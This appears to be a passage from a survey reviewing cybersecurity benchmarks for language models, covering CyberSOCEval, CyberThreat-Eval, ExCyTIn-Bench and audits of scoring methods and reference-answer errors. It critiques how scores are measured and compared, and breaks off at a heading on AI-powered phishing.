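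Two of the study's examples of failure on emerging threats date from 2023. In one, attackers exploiting the flaw CVE-2023-23397 had moved to a newer attack tool, but a model recommended countermeasures for an older one. In the other, a model underestimated the MOVEit attack by treating it as having a single victim, and missed the effects on organisations, such as the BBC, that relied on the payroll company Zellis.

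MOVEit is a good example of a surprising attack, but it was no longer unseen when the researchers tested their models. Even the training data of Llama 3.1, one of the older models in the study, runs to December 2023, seven months after the attack began. The researchers instructed the models to ignore anything after a given date, but an instruction can't remove what a model has learned. A model might therefore succeed on MOVEit because it had learned the outcome in training, or fail because it hadn't learned the case well or had followed the instruction.

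The age of CyberTeam's data is also a problem. The question counts for all 30 tasks in Meng and colleagues' 2026 paper match those Liu and colleagues reported in May 2025, so the dataset has probably not changed. The 2026 paper tests newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, but adds no newer attacks.

The failure study isn't an independent check on CyberTeam either. Six of its seven authors also worked on the 2026 CyberTeam paper, and it uses CyberTeam's questions and many of the same databases. If a CyberTeam reference answer is wrong, the failure study may count a correct response as a failure, and another team working from separate incident data would be more likely to notice. The overlap doesn't make the study's findings wrong, and the researchers deserve some credit for publishing a long list of failures on their own benchmark.

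The study gives a reason to doubt that high scores on recorded attacks carry over to new ones, since models often replaced an unusual attack with a common one even when they had a description of it. It doesn't show how much accuracy would fall. Measuring that would require testing the same models on attacks from before and after their training data ended, with questions of similar type and difficulty, and reporting the two scores separately.

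## CyberSOCEval, CyberThreat-Eval and ExCyTIn-Bench: tests built from companies' material

CyberTeam combines 23 sources, but most contain records prepared for others to use. Security companies also have rawer material: their tools' records of malicious programs running, their analysts' sorting of each day's news, and network logs of attacks. Three benchmarks draw on this material. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tests models on malware analysis and threat reports. Chen and colleagues built CyberThreat-Eval from the daily work of analysts at a large technology company, evidently Microsoft. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) lets models search the logs of a simulated company.

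| | CyberSOCEval | CyberThreat-Eval | ExCyTIn-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Meta, CrowdStrike | Mostly Microsoft | Microsoft, Pennsylvania State University and others |
| Material | Malware analysis output, 45 threat reports | Articles that one team handled | 57 tables of logs |
| Attacks | Five types of Windows malware, plus those in the reports | Those in the articles | Eight simulated attacks |
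| Items | 609 malware and 588 report questions | 488 articles to sort, 55 to search from, 412 to write about | 589 test questions |
| Scoring | Exact set of correct options | Expert labels and a model as judge | Final answer, with partial credit |
| Best published result | 34% on malware, 53% on reports shown as images | 40% of accepted articles relevant, 60% of priorities right | 0.606 out of 1 |

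### CyberSOCEval: malware in a sandbox

Meta and the security company CrowdStrike made CyberSOCEval for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. For the malware questions, the researchers chose public samples that target businesses using Windows and ran them in CrowdStrike's sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. The sandbox's report lists the processes the program started, the files it wrote, its network connections and any behaviour that looked suspicious. A Llama model, told to act as an experienced analyst, then wrote hard interview questions on eight topics. The researchers used a model to discard invalid questions, and security experts checked every remaining question and edited some.

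The other questions come from reports by CrowdStrike and three US government bodies. The researchers wanted reports that covered a variety of attackers in at least medium technical depth, so this half of the test shares the bias of published reports. Some questions follow a fixed list of topics, such as the phases of an attack. For others, a model extracted chains of facts, for example that a group uses malware that exploits a certain flaw, and then wrote a question that requires combining several of those facts.

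The researchers wanted the checking model to reject any question about a report if the report states the answer directly. But for one of the two methods, the code printed in the paper prepares the instructions for this check and then sends the model the earlier prompt again. If the real program did the same, human review was the only safeguard against such questions.

The paper illustrates the malware questions with a simplified report on invoice_scanner.exe, a program that starts other programs, writes a malicious file and contacts two outside addresses. One question is which of four Windows functions most strongly indicates process injection, in which a program runs its code inside another program. The answer is CreateRemoteThread, which starts a task in another process.

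The real questions have more options and often several correct ones. Suppose B, D and F are correct. A model that chooses only B and D gets no credit, just like a model that chooses A. The researchers also report a more lenient measure, the Jaccard score, which divides the number of correct options chosen by the number of options that are either correct or chosen. Choosing B and D would score 2/3. The two measures can differ widely. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* reports that a CyberPal 2.0 model with 4 billion parameters gets 19.4% of the report questions exactly right but has an average Jaccard score of 51.9%.

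An analyst could answer the question about process injection without reading the report on invoice_scanner.exe. If the real test contains many such questions, it partly measures general knowledge. Deason and colleagues found that cutting the sandbox reports down to their essential fields hardly changed accuracy, which they take as a sign that models can find the relevant facts in long, noisy reports. But the shortened reports keep the sandbox's verdict, its ATT&CK labels and the name of the malware family. Some questions may need only those labels, or no report at all. Running the test without reports would show how many questions models can answer from general knowledge or guessing.

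### What the sandbox can record

The malware samples fall into five categories:

- ransomware;
- programs that steal passwords and other sensitive data;
- Remcos, a family of remote access tools;
- programs that disable security software;
- programs that tamper with the hooks security software uses to observe other programs.

The last two attack the kind of product that CrowdStrike sells. They are sensible choices for a company whose customers rely on that product, but an organisation that mainly worries about fraudulent invoices would choose differently. The sandbox also runs 32-bit Windows 7, so malware written only for 64-bit systems can't run in it.

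The question writer had to derive the correct options from the sandbox report, so a behaviour the sandbox missed can't be a correct answer unless one of the experts added it. Because all the samples are malicious, the test doesn't measure how often a model would flag a harmless program as malware.

Deason and colleagues argue that the malware questions are also relevant to fileless attacks, in which the attacker types commands or misuses existing programs instead of running a malicious file. They reason that most system events look the same in the logs however they started. For example, a program can run the same command that an attacker would type. This argument is plausible for questions about what an event does, but less convincing for questions about whether the event is an attack, because administrators type many of the same commands and a fileless attack may leave no suspicious file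 as evidence.

The researchers plan to add logs from simulated fileless attacks, theft of sensitive data, and examples from Linux and mobile devices. They would also like to test whether models can extract the entities and relationships in a report, but they could not agree on a common vocabulary or on objective reference answers. A test of incident response is also missing, partly because the right priority depends on the business. The researchers warn that scores do not predict a model's accuracy in any particular organisation, and recommend using them only to compare models.

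### CyberSOCEval scores and a corrected bug

The models originally tested, which predate GPT-5, scored 23% to 34% on malware and 43% to 53% on reports shown as page images. They scored 5 to 10 points higher on the reports when given the text instead. Always guessing a single option on the report questions would score about 5.7%, because 201 of the 588 questions have one correct option out of up to six. The researchers put the upper end for guessing at 2.9%, which assumes always picking two options. The difference matters little for the leading models, but the untrained Qwen3 4B model's 6.0% in the CyberPal comparison is about what guessing would score.

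The first version of the paper gave lower malware scores, roughly 15% to 28%, according to Cyber Security News. A Microsoft team then found a bug in the malware test's code, and Deason and colleagues corrected the results. The correction raised both ends of the range by at least six points, more than the gap between many of the models.

*CT0* (2026) reports one of the newest results, in which a Qwen model answered 97 of 478 malware questions correctly (20.3%). The 95% interval, from 16.6% to 24.3%, accounts for several questions sharing one sandbox report. It is barely wider than the interval for independent questions, so the shared reports reduce precision only slightly, at least for this model. Neither this result nor the CyberPal score shows what today's leading models can do.

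### CyberThreat-Eval: one team's decisions

CyberThreat-Eval replaces most of the multiple-choice questions with decisions analysts make at work. A model first accepts or rejects each of 488 articles and assigns a priority to those it accepts. For 55 articles, it searches the web for more evidence. It also extracts indicators of compromise, labels ATT&CK techniques, and describes the attacker and the root cause of the incident.

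The experts contribute judgements that no database contains, especially about which articles aren't worth reading. The published rates imply that they accepted only 99 of the 488 articles. GPT-4o, working from short descriptions, accepted about 273 and missed only one of the 99. Chen and colleagues stress that just 36% of the articles it accepted were relevant, but accepting every article would have given 20%. Using GPT-4o would save the team from reading over 200 articles, but they would miss one relevant article. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how important the missed article was. Surprisingly, GPT-4o did worse when given the full articles, as only 30% of those it accepted were relevant.

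The priority task shows how much depends on the company's rules. Analysts choose a type of threat and a type of target, and a table gives the priority, from 1 for the most urgent to 5. Part of the table looks like this:

| Threat | One company | Multiple countries | Platform or service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing campaign | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| New malware | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploited flaw, severity below 9 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
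| Exploited flaw, severity 9 or above | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose an article says that attackers in several countries' networks are exploiting the 9.3 flaw from the engineering firm's case. "Multiple countries" seems a natural description of the target, but it leads to a 5, the score the company uses for combinations it does not consider to exist. If the analysts classed the file-transfer program as a platform, the reference answer would be 1. A model could interpret the attack correctly and still be wrong by four points because it lacked information about this convention.

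The full table has nine types of threat, and supply-chain compromise isn't one of them, so an analyst would have to file a malicious software update under something like new malware. The table also doesn't account for the reader's own circumstances. Phishing aimed at one company always gets a lower priority than phishing aimed at a whole country, although the targeted company would rank them the other way round. This ranking makes sense for a provider with customers in many countries, but the benchmark can't measure whether a model would set sensible priorities for a hospital or a small charity.

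The company's products also influence what counts as good work. In one of the paper's examples, the team's AI system drafted a report on a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access software. The report lists the Ivanti versions that fix the flaw, but the only countermeasure it recommends is Microsoft's vulnerability management product. The benchmark doesn't score countermeasures, so this advice didn't affect any model's result.

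### How reliable the expert scores are

Models did especially badly at labelling ATT&CK techniques. Of the techniques GPT-4o named, 28% were in the experts' labels, and it found 23% of those labels. This gives an F1 score of about 25%, compared with GPT-4's 64% on CTIBench's short malware descriptions. Full articles are probably harder because the behaviour is scattered among other details. But expert labels are also uncertain, and without a second analyst's score on the same articles, nobody can tell how much of the shortfall is due to the models.

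A comparison in Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues' *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) has the same problem. GPT-4o scored 91% on a multiple-choice test of security knowledge on which human experts averaged 72%, yet no model did acceptable work on the harder parts of CyberThreat-Eval. The survey concludes that the apparent advantage over humans was an artefact of the test. Equally, the models may know more than the experts but be unable to use that knowledge to write good reports. CyberThreat-Eval also applies Microsoft's criteria, under which an analyst from another company might lose points too.

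Two of the tasks use a language model as judge. For web searches, the judge decides whether each page a model found adds information to the original article. The instructions printed in the paper don't require the two pages to describe the same incident, so an irrelevant page could count as a success. By this measure, GPT-4o found 3.5 useful pages per article, and the version trained on the team's data found 0.4. The researchers suggest that training made the second model more selective, which would lower its score here.

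For the descriptions of attackers and root causes, experts reviewed the judge's decisions on about 100 examples, and the researchers improved its instructions over two rounds. They report over 95% agreement afterwards. This figure would be more convincing if it came from examples not used to improve the instructions.

Some results look like copying errors. On all six measures of how well models described attackers, o3-mini and the specially trained GPT-4o differ by at most 0.001 on a five-point scale, which is very unlikely for two separate models. The team's AI system raised the precision of extracted indicators by 26 percentage points according to the text, but by between 2 and 5 points according to the table. A rerun would be worthwhile, both to check these results and to test current models, which are far ahead of GPT-4o and o3-mini, the latest models with published scores.

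Chen and colleagues discuss the limits of the models more than those of the benchmark, which they plan to expand. Training a model on the same team's past decisions raised the share of articles it prioritized correctly only from 57% to 60%. That difference of three or four articles is too small to show whether a model can learn a company's conventions this way.

### ExCyTIn-Bench: eight attacks on a ski company

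ExCyTIn-Bench requires models to find the evidence themselves by querying a database. Its setting is Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that Microsoft uses to demonstrate security products. The company has accounts, email, devices and monitoring software in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the researchers simulated both ordinary activity and attacks. A model can submit up to 25 queries or answers, and it has to work out what the database's tables contain.

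The researchers reproduced eight attacks that had really happened to Azure customers:

| Attack | Duration | Test questions | Claude Opus 4.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, modelled on a 2021 campaign | 47 minutes | 98 | 0.567 |
| Document with a malicious macro that installs a backdoor | 80 minutes | 82 | 0.754 |
| Fileless attack with process injection | 25 minutes | 11 | 0.764 |
| Hands-on intrusion involving a phishing link | 8 hours | 98 | 0.491 |
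| Phishing email, theft of login-server keys and spread through the network | 5 days | 100 | 0.514 |
| Takeover of accounts for email fraud | 17 minutes | 57 | 0.825 |
| Manipulation of finances in SAP business software | 88 minutes | 87 | 0.545 |
| Theft of login details for the company's network | 11 minutes | 56 | 0.664 |

Phishing is much better represented here than in the vulnerability databases, but supply-chain compromise is missing from the list, so scores on these questions can't show how a model would investigate a malicious update. To answer the questions, a model has to find accounts, addresses and other details that the attack left in the logs, rather than decide whether an email is phishing.

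To create the questions, the researchers turned each attack into a graph that connects security alerts to the accounts, devices or addresses they mention. A program picks two alerts, and a language model writes a question that gives the first as background and asks for a detail connected to the second.

In one example, the model has to find an account's security identifier. The reference solution looks up the user's ID, then uses it to find the identifier. GPT-4o took a longer route through the email logs but still received the full score of 1 for the right answer. If it had submitted a wrong identifier but mentioned the correct user ID, it would have received 0.4. In longer investigations, the step before that is worth another 0.16, and each earlier step is worth 40% of the one after it. Because averages can include partial credit, Claude Opus 4.5's 0.606 doesn't mean it solved 60.6% of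 the questions.

GPT-4o also judges the answers, and it accepts an answer with two addresses if one of them is right. The researchers' security experts thought narrowing the search to two would still help an analyst. The researchers checked 163 of its judgements by hand and found no errors.

### Alerts decide what a model can find

Every answer in ExCyTIn-Bench is connected to an alert, so Microsoft's detection rules limit what the questions can cover. An attacker's action that raised no alert can't be the answer to a question, even if the logs contain evidence of it.

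Wu and colleagues tried to simulate an attack that evades detection by removing the alert tables from the database. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. With only the alert tables, it rose to 0.459. The first result shows that models can sometimes answer questions without alerts. But the questions still start from an alert and concern something that Microsoft's software had flagged, so the test is closer to investigating a known attack with missing records than to discovering an undetected one. Microsoft has since released another benchmark, CTI-REALM, which tests agents on detection engineering (creating and testing the rules that raise alerts).

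The model also starts with the information that there was an attack. In practice, analysts spend much of their time deciding whether an alert matters. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a separate benchmark for that decision that includes both harmless activity and attacks.

Most of the investigations are fairly short. In 70% of the test questions, the shortest path from the first alert to the answer has three links, and only 32 of the 589 questions have paths of seven or more. As *DiagChain* (2026) notes, performance varies with path length, so this mix affects the overall score.

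The precision of a score depends more on the number of attacks than on the number of questions. If the 589 questions were independent, the standard error of Claude Opus 4.5's score would be at most 0.02. Averaging its scores on the eight attacks gives 0.64, with a standard error of about 0.045, assuming the attacks are a random sample. Its lead over GPT-5.1, which scored 0.582, also depends on which attacks the researchers chose. Two-thirds of the lead comes from one attack, the malicious macro, and GPT-5.1 did better on three of the others.

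ExCyTIn-Bench scores partly reflect skill with databases. Across models, the share of queries that worked correlated with the score at 0.86. Models have to discover the database tables themselves, which Wu and colleagues defend because analysts sometimes have to do the same. But an analyst who has worked at a company for a year would know most of the tables, so a model given a good description of them might do better than it does on the benchmark.

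Microsoft (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 56.2% on ExCyTIn-Bench, with a drop of nearly 19% when the model reasoned less, but Deason and colleagues found no large advantage for reasoning models on CyberSOCEval. Reasoning may help more with planning a series of queries than with choosing answers from a list. Microsoft also notes that GPT-4o had reached 56.3% with worked examples and repeated attempts. Those retries depended on feedback from the test that an answer had fallen short, which no analyst's software can provide during a real attack.

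### Realism, breadth and outside checks

Company material has an advantage over CVE records because a model can't have memorised logs or expert labels before they were published, but this advantage shrinks after release. Wu and colleagues consider leaks of ExCyTIn-Bench into training data unlikely because the benchmark is new, but Microsoft was inviting developers to download it in October 2025. Microsoft also uses feedback from the benchmark to improve its own security models. That is a good use of it, but those models' scores on the same eight attacks would then be weaker evidence of how well they handle other attacks.

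In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested newer models on the logs of BOTS v1, an exercise about two attacks on a fictional company, which the security company Splunk published years ago. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%. Some models could also answer many of the questions without the logs, so they had probably learned the answers in training. The models got hints after wrong answers, and for 23 of the 31 questions they received findings from earlier in the case. The scores are still strong evidence that current models can search security logs competently. ExCyTIn-Bench's published scores are probably out of date, but the BOTS results don't show that it would now be easy.

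Publishing a test also lets other people find mistakes in it. Microsoft's team could find and report the bug in CyberSOCEval because Meta and CrowdStrike had released their code. A similar bug in a private test could distort every model's scores for years.

Outsiders still can't check how the companies selected the material. They can recalculate the answer to any of the 609 malware questions and read the 488 articles in CyberThreat-Eval, but they can't see which samples CrowdStrike rejected or which articles the CyberThreat-Eval team's crawler never collected. Deason and colleagues say that they chose malware by how common it was, and Wu and colleagues chose documented attacks on Azure customers. Both rules are reasonable, but a company mostly sees attacks on its own customers, through its own products, so malware that is common in its data may be less common in a competitor's.

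*SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by using a simulation with 29 attack scenarios that other people can rerun or extend. The simulation collects system logs, application logs and network traffic, and models have to say how far an attack has progressed. The best of eight models got 44.4% of 216 cases right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four equally common answers. The 29 scenarios offer more variety than ExCyTIn-Bench's eight, but the answer categories are defined by what happens on a server, so the results are weak evidence of how well models handle email fraud. Models are also given evidence that the researchers have already selected and linked, whereas in ExCyTIn-Bench they have to look for it.

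ExCyTIn-Bench is probably the most relevant of these tests for a company that uses Azure and Microsoft's security products. Wu and colleagues say their method would also work with Google's or Amazon's cloud logs, but someone would have to simulate the attacks and collect the alerts there. Microsoft has also announced benchmarks based on the threats in each customer's own systems. These could match a customer's risks much better than Alpine Ski House does, but the customer couldn't compare its results directly with another company's because the attacks would differ.

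## Two re-tests: full-length reports and a common scoring method

A model can score differently on two benchmarks because they cover different attacks, or because one uses longer texts, a different prompt or stricter marking. Researchers have begun to separate these causes. Some give models full-length threat reports, and others re-run existing benchmarks with a common scoring method.

### From short passages to full reports

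Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* that earlier tests of information extraction were too easy. In the studies they list, models read an average of 18 to 106 words at a time, and 83% to 89% of what they extracted was correct. Mezzi and colleagues instead used 350 public reports on campaigns by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020. The average report has 3,009 words and the longest has 21,569.

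GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 had to extract four things from each report. One was the attack vector in the ordinary sense, such as "spear-phishing attachment" or "supply chain compromise". In the table, precision is the share of a model's answers that were right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the model found.

| Item to extract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
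| Group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (group and starting date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Attack vector | 53–68% | 74–83% |

Mezzi and colleagues conclude that models are unreliable on real reports. An analyst who patched every vulnerability the models listed would waste about three in ten patches and still miss at least one in ten exploited vulnerabilities.

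The results are weaker evidence that length lowers accuracy. The earlier studies used different models, tasks and texts, and the models named groups in full reports about as accurately as earlier models had extracted facts from sentences. A direct test would give a model each report twice, once in full and once cut to the relevant paragraph. Mezzi and colleagues show this comparison for a single example, where the model answered perfectly from the paragraph but added wrong groups and dates when given the whole report.

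Short texts can also be hard. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports. The sentences average 18 words, but many describe several techniques and 38% describe none. The best of seven open models, DeepSeek-V2.5, had an F1 score of 22%, compared with GPT-4's 64% on CTIBench's malware descriptions. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that untidy text lowers scores even when it is short.

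Some of the shortfall may come from the labels. The two annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.68 and was below the researchers' standard of 0.7 for 49 of the 114 techniques. The sentences also all come from one website, The DFIR Report. Phishing accounts for about 55 of the labels (2.7%), and 27 techniques occur only once.

### Consistency and confidence

Mezzi and colleagues also ran each extraction ten times with identical settings. They call the models inconsistent, although the intervals for the average scores were at most three percentage points wide. An analyst needs to know how often a model names a different vulnerability when given the same report again. The intervals don't measure this, because individual answers could change often while the average stayed the same.

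To assess confidence, the researchers compared the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to its answers with how often those answers were right. The average gap was 13 to 28 points, depending on the item. They describe this as overconfidence, but the measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. GPT-4o named the right group 87% of the time, so overconfidence alone could have produced a gap of at most 13 points for that item. The reported gap was 16 points, so the model was probably underconfident in some cases.

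Giving the models a few worked examples raised the precision of all three on vulnerabilities by six or seven points, but lowered their scores on groups. Training them further on part of the data had mixed effects, but those results need checking because GPT-4o and Mistral have identical precision and recall on all four items after training. Someone probably copied one set of scores into the wrong row.

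In a separate task, the models had to describe a group from its name and a short profile. Gemini classified 2% of the groups correctly by type, such as criminal or state-sponsored. Mezzi and colleagues interpret this as an almost complete lack of knowledge. With a few examples in the prompt, Gemini's accuracy rose to 54%. A few examples can't teach a model about dozens of groups, so the examples more likely showed it which words the answer key used.

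### Mentioned in the report or used in the attack

Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, tested newer models on the same collection of reports. The main subjects were two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol as a stronger comparison. At first sight, the models seem to have become much worse:

| | Precision, 2025 study | Precision, 2026 study | Recall, 2025 study | Recall, 2026 study |
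|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 87–89% | 28–34% | 87–89% | 96–98% |
| Vulnerabilities | 67–72% | 6–7% | 87–90% | 86–88% |

The 2026 columns cover the two inexpensive models. GPT-6.1-Sol did no better on vulnerabilities, with a precision of 5.7% and a recall of 89.9%.

Precision dropped mainly because Qian counted everything the models extracted as a prediction, while the reference answers list only the main group and vulnerabilities in each campaign. GLM-5.3-Flash gave an average of 15 CVE numbers per report, and the reference answers contain at most two. Even if it had found both every time, its precision would have been about 13%. When Qian limited DeepSeek to three vulnerabilities per report, its precision rose from 6% to 38%, although its average F1 score per report hardly changed.

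To find out what the extra answers were, Qian sampled 360 of the models' answers and classified them.

| Type of answer | Share reported | Share of false positives only |
|---|---|---|
| In the report, but only as background | 65.6% | 75% |
| Relevant to the attack, but missing from the reference answers | 19.9% | 23% |
| No support in the text | 1.2% | 1% |
| Matches a reference answer | 12.7% | – |
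| Other | 0.6% | 1% |

Qian presents the reported figures as shares of the false positives, but they add up to 100% only if they include the 12.7% of answers that matched the reference. The last column therefore leaves those answers out. By either count, the models rarely invented anything and mostly copied real names and numbers unrelated to the attack.

Suppose a report on the intrusion at the engineering firm also mentions that the same group had exploited a different flaw two years earlier. A model that lists both flaws is right if the task is to index every vulnerability in the report. If the firm wants to know how the intruder got in, listing the second flaw is a mistake and could lead someone to patch the wrong program. The score for the same answer therefore depends on which task the test's makers had in mind.

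The answers in the 19.9% are a different problem because they concern the right attack and a reasonable analyst might accept them. Counting them as correct would raise precision from about 13% to 33% with no change to the models.

These shares are uncertain because two language models did the labelling and a third settled their disagreements. The labelling models had to judge whether an item was relevant to the attack, which the tested models did badly, although judging one item at a time is easier. They also rejected about a fifth of the answers that matched the reference. Qian plans to have people check a sample, which should show whether the labelling models or the reference answers are wrong.

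The two studies also defined "attack vector" differently. Mezzi and colleagues counted 170 techniques used to exploit the vulnerabilities, while Qian counted 395 ways the attackers first got in, using the same collection. Scores on this item are therefore not comparable, and neither study gives separate results for phishing or supply-chain compromise.

Qian also asked the models for confidence ratings. These were usually at least 80%, but only 5% to 32% of the answers counted as correct. The number of times a model repeated an answer in five attempts predicted correctness better. The 30% of answers that a model repeated most often had a precision 12 to 23 percentage points above its average.

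But a repeated claim can still be false. Qian inserted a sentence about an invented vulnerability into 45 reports and stated that it was unrelated to the case. DeepSeek still linked the vulnerability to the attack in 26.7% of the reports, and GLM in 4.5%. When the inserted sentence blamed a different organisation for the attack, DeepSeek accepted it in 73% of cases and GLM in 96%. This result counts less against the models, since a model given only the report has little basis for rejecting the claim.

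### The same answers under different marking rules

*Ranked by the Matcher* (Hakim and Song, 2026) measured the scoring method's effect more directly by keeping the models' answers fixed. It studied systems that turn reports into short statements, such as "APT29 uses Cobalt Strike". If the reference answer is "APT29 deployed Cobalt Strike Beacon", one scoring rule might accept the statement and another might reject it.

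The F1 score of one set of answers ranged from 0.16 to 0.70, depending on the scoring rule. When Hakim and Song scored ten systems under eight rules, 11 of the 45 pairs of systems changed places in the ranking. They could reconstruct the original rule for only five of the twelve systems and benchmarks they examined, but a single person made that assessment and may have missed rules that appear only in the code.

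No automatic rule based on wording or similarity agreed with human reviewers on more than 71% of 378 test cases. A language model acting as judge agreed with them far more often. The scoring method affects results less when the answer is a single identifier, as in root-cause mapping, but different names for the same thing can still affect the score. In one comparison by Qian, accepting aliases such as Winnti Group for APT41 raised DeepSeek's precision on groups from 39% to 57%.

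### Eight benchmarks with one scoring method

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) re-ran eight cybersecurity benchmarks, including CTIBench and AthenaBench, on ten models. Together the benchmarks have 48,662 questions in 23 tasks, but 30,000 of the questions come from RedSage-Bench, a more general multiple-choice test. The strongest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the results don't cover today's strongest models.

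The researchers ran each benchmark as released, filling in any missing instructions, and then again with standard settings. In the second run, GPT-5.4 identified and marked every answer, including its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-marked almost all the other models' answers, and its verdicts matched GPT-5.4's in 99.6% of cases.

Some original scores were meaningless. On CTIBench's root-cause task, the scoring program could read only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct and the program ignored the rest, so the model scored 100%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong gives 0.2%, and the standard scoring method gives 70.9%. On RedSage-Bench, the software stopped Qwen3.6 at its first line break, before it gave an answer. Removing that limit raised its score from 0% to 85.9%.

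Such failures mostly affected models whose answers had an unexpected format, and reading a few answers would reveal them. GPT-5.4's scores on CTIBench's knowledge and root-cause tasks changed by only 0.2 points. Rankings changed more widely, with nine of the ten models moving at least three places on at least one benchmark.

On CTIBench's technique extraction task, GPT-5.4 scored only 5% in the audit, far below GPT-4's score from 2024. The original F1 score gives partial credit, while Berriche and colleagues appear to have required the complete list of techniques. Descriptions average between six and seven techniques, so under that rule a model can find nearly all of them every time and still score close to zero.

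### Errors in the reference answers

Berriche and colleagues also looked for wrong reference answers. They flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models with readable answers agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these against official databases and other authoritative sources. It found the reference answer wrong and the models' answer right in 238 cases (23.8%), the reference answer right in 653, and both wrong in 16. The other 91 remained uncertain. Two people reviewed 50 of these decisions and confirmed 46.

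The researchers checked only questions on which the models disagreed with the reference answer, so the 23.8% error rate doesn't apply to whole benchmarks. A random sample would probably contain a much smaller share of errors. The 238 confirmed errors amount to 0.5% of all the questions, but this isn't an estimate of the total error rate, because the method can't detect a wrong reference answer that most of the models also gave.

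Some of these errors reflect disagreements between official sources. One CTIBench question describes a flaw that could make a system unavailable and mentions no other harm. The NVD's own rating, which CTIBench used, also includes serious damage to the confidentiality and integrity of data. A second official rating in the same NVD record, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes no such damage. The models gave CISA's rating, which fits the description better.

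### Attribution with the scoring held constant

The audit gives some idea of how much source choice matters, because it reports scores for similar CTIBench and AthenaBench tasks before and after the scoring was standardised. Of the original attribution scores in the audit, only CTIBench's gave credit for related groups. The standard method accepts true aliases but not related groups on either benchmark.

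| Attribution score | CTIBench, original | AthenaBench, original | CTIBench, standard | AthenaBench, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 47% | 82% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 33% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70% | 0% | 38% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6 | 62% | 14% | 20% | 16% |

Standardising the test procedure removed most of the gap for Llama and Qwen, so their original scores differed largely because of the procedure. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still scored 40 points higher on CTIBench, a difference of about five standard errors. The choice of reports must account for most of that difference. CTIBench's reports may contain better clues, or the models may have learned more of them in training.

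The two models scored similarly on root-cause mapping in both benchmarks. With the standard method, GPT-5.4 scored 74.2% on CTIBench and 71.5% on AthenaBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 75.4% and 73.6%. Both benchmarks take these questions from the NVD, but from different periods, so the comparison doesn't show whether a different source would change the scores.

### Why similar tasks rank models differently

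Berriche and colleagues measured how closely two tasks' rankings of the ten models agree, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The CTIBench and AthenaBench rankings agreed only weakly, at 0.29 for severity prediction and 0.24 for attribution. A value of 0.29 means about 29 of the 45 pairs of models appear in the same order in both rankings and 16 in the opposite order. With only ten models, two unrelated rankings would often agree this well by chance.

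The researchers largely blame incompatible scoring rules. They cite partial credit and the treatment of aliases for attribution, and opposite scales for severity, where a low score is good on CTIBench and bad on AthenaBench.

The published scores support this explanation for attribution, where agreement rises to about 0.5 under the standard method, but not for severity. Opposite scales would make the agreement negative, and the original scores give an agreement of 0.58 when ranked from best to worst on both tasks. The reported 0.29 seems to come from the standardised scores, so other differences between the tasks, or chance, must explain it.

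### One component and 95.25% of the variance

Berriche and colleagues also used principal component analysis, a method for finding a few patterns that explain most of the variation in a table of numbers. One pattern explained 95.25% of the variance in the ten models' scores on the 23 tasks. They conclude that most tasks separate strong models from weak ones in much the same way, so more such tasks would add little information.

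The figure probably means something else. The researchers describe a table with one row per task and one column per model, and say that they standardised the columns. This puts every model's scores on the same scale and removes the differences between the models' averages. What remains is mainly how hard each task is. An invented example shows the effect:

| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
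| Knowledge | 90% | 85% |
| Root-cause mapping | 70% | 75% |
| Technique extraction | 10% | 5% |

Here one component explains 99.6% of the variance, although which model is better varies by task. The figure would stay the same if model B scored five points lower on every task.

The real scores have a similar pattern. With the standard method, all ten models scored below 9% on CTIBench's technique extraction and above 68% on every RedSage-Bench task. So the 95.25% mostly shows that the same tasks are hard for all the models. To find out whether the models rank similarly on each task, the researchers could standardise each task's scores instead and repeat the analysis.

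### Attacks that no task contains

Even if all 23 tasks ranked the models identically, this would not show how the models do on an attack that none of the tasks contains, because nobody has scores for that attack to correlate with the others. Many of the existing tasks also draw on the same few catalogues, so their scores may agree only because some models know those catalogues better than others. Berriche and colleagues note that they tested whether scores are reliable, not whether the benchmarks measure real-world ability.

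If the rankings were consistent, a buyer would still have some reason to expect the strongest model on known attacks to be the strongest on a new kind, but could not infer from them how well it would perform. On AthenaBench, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on knowledge, 66% on technique extraction and 30% on attribution under the standard method. No one could have predicted the third score from the first two alone, even though all three tasks belong to the same benchmark. A task involving a malicious software update may differ from these three more than they differ from each other.

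## AI-powered phishing

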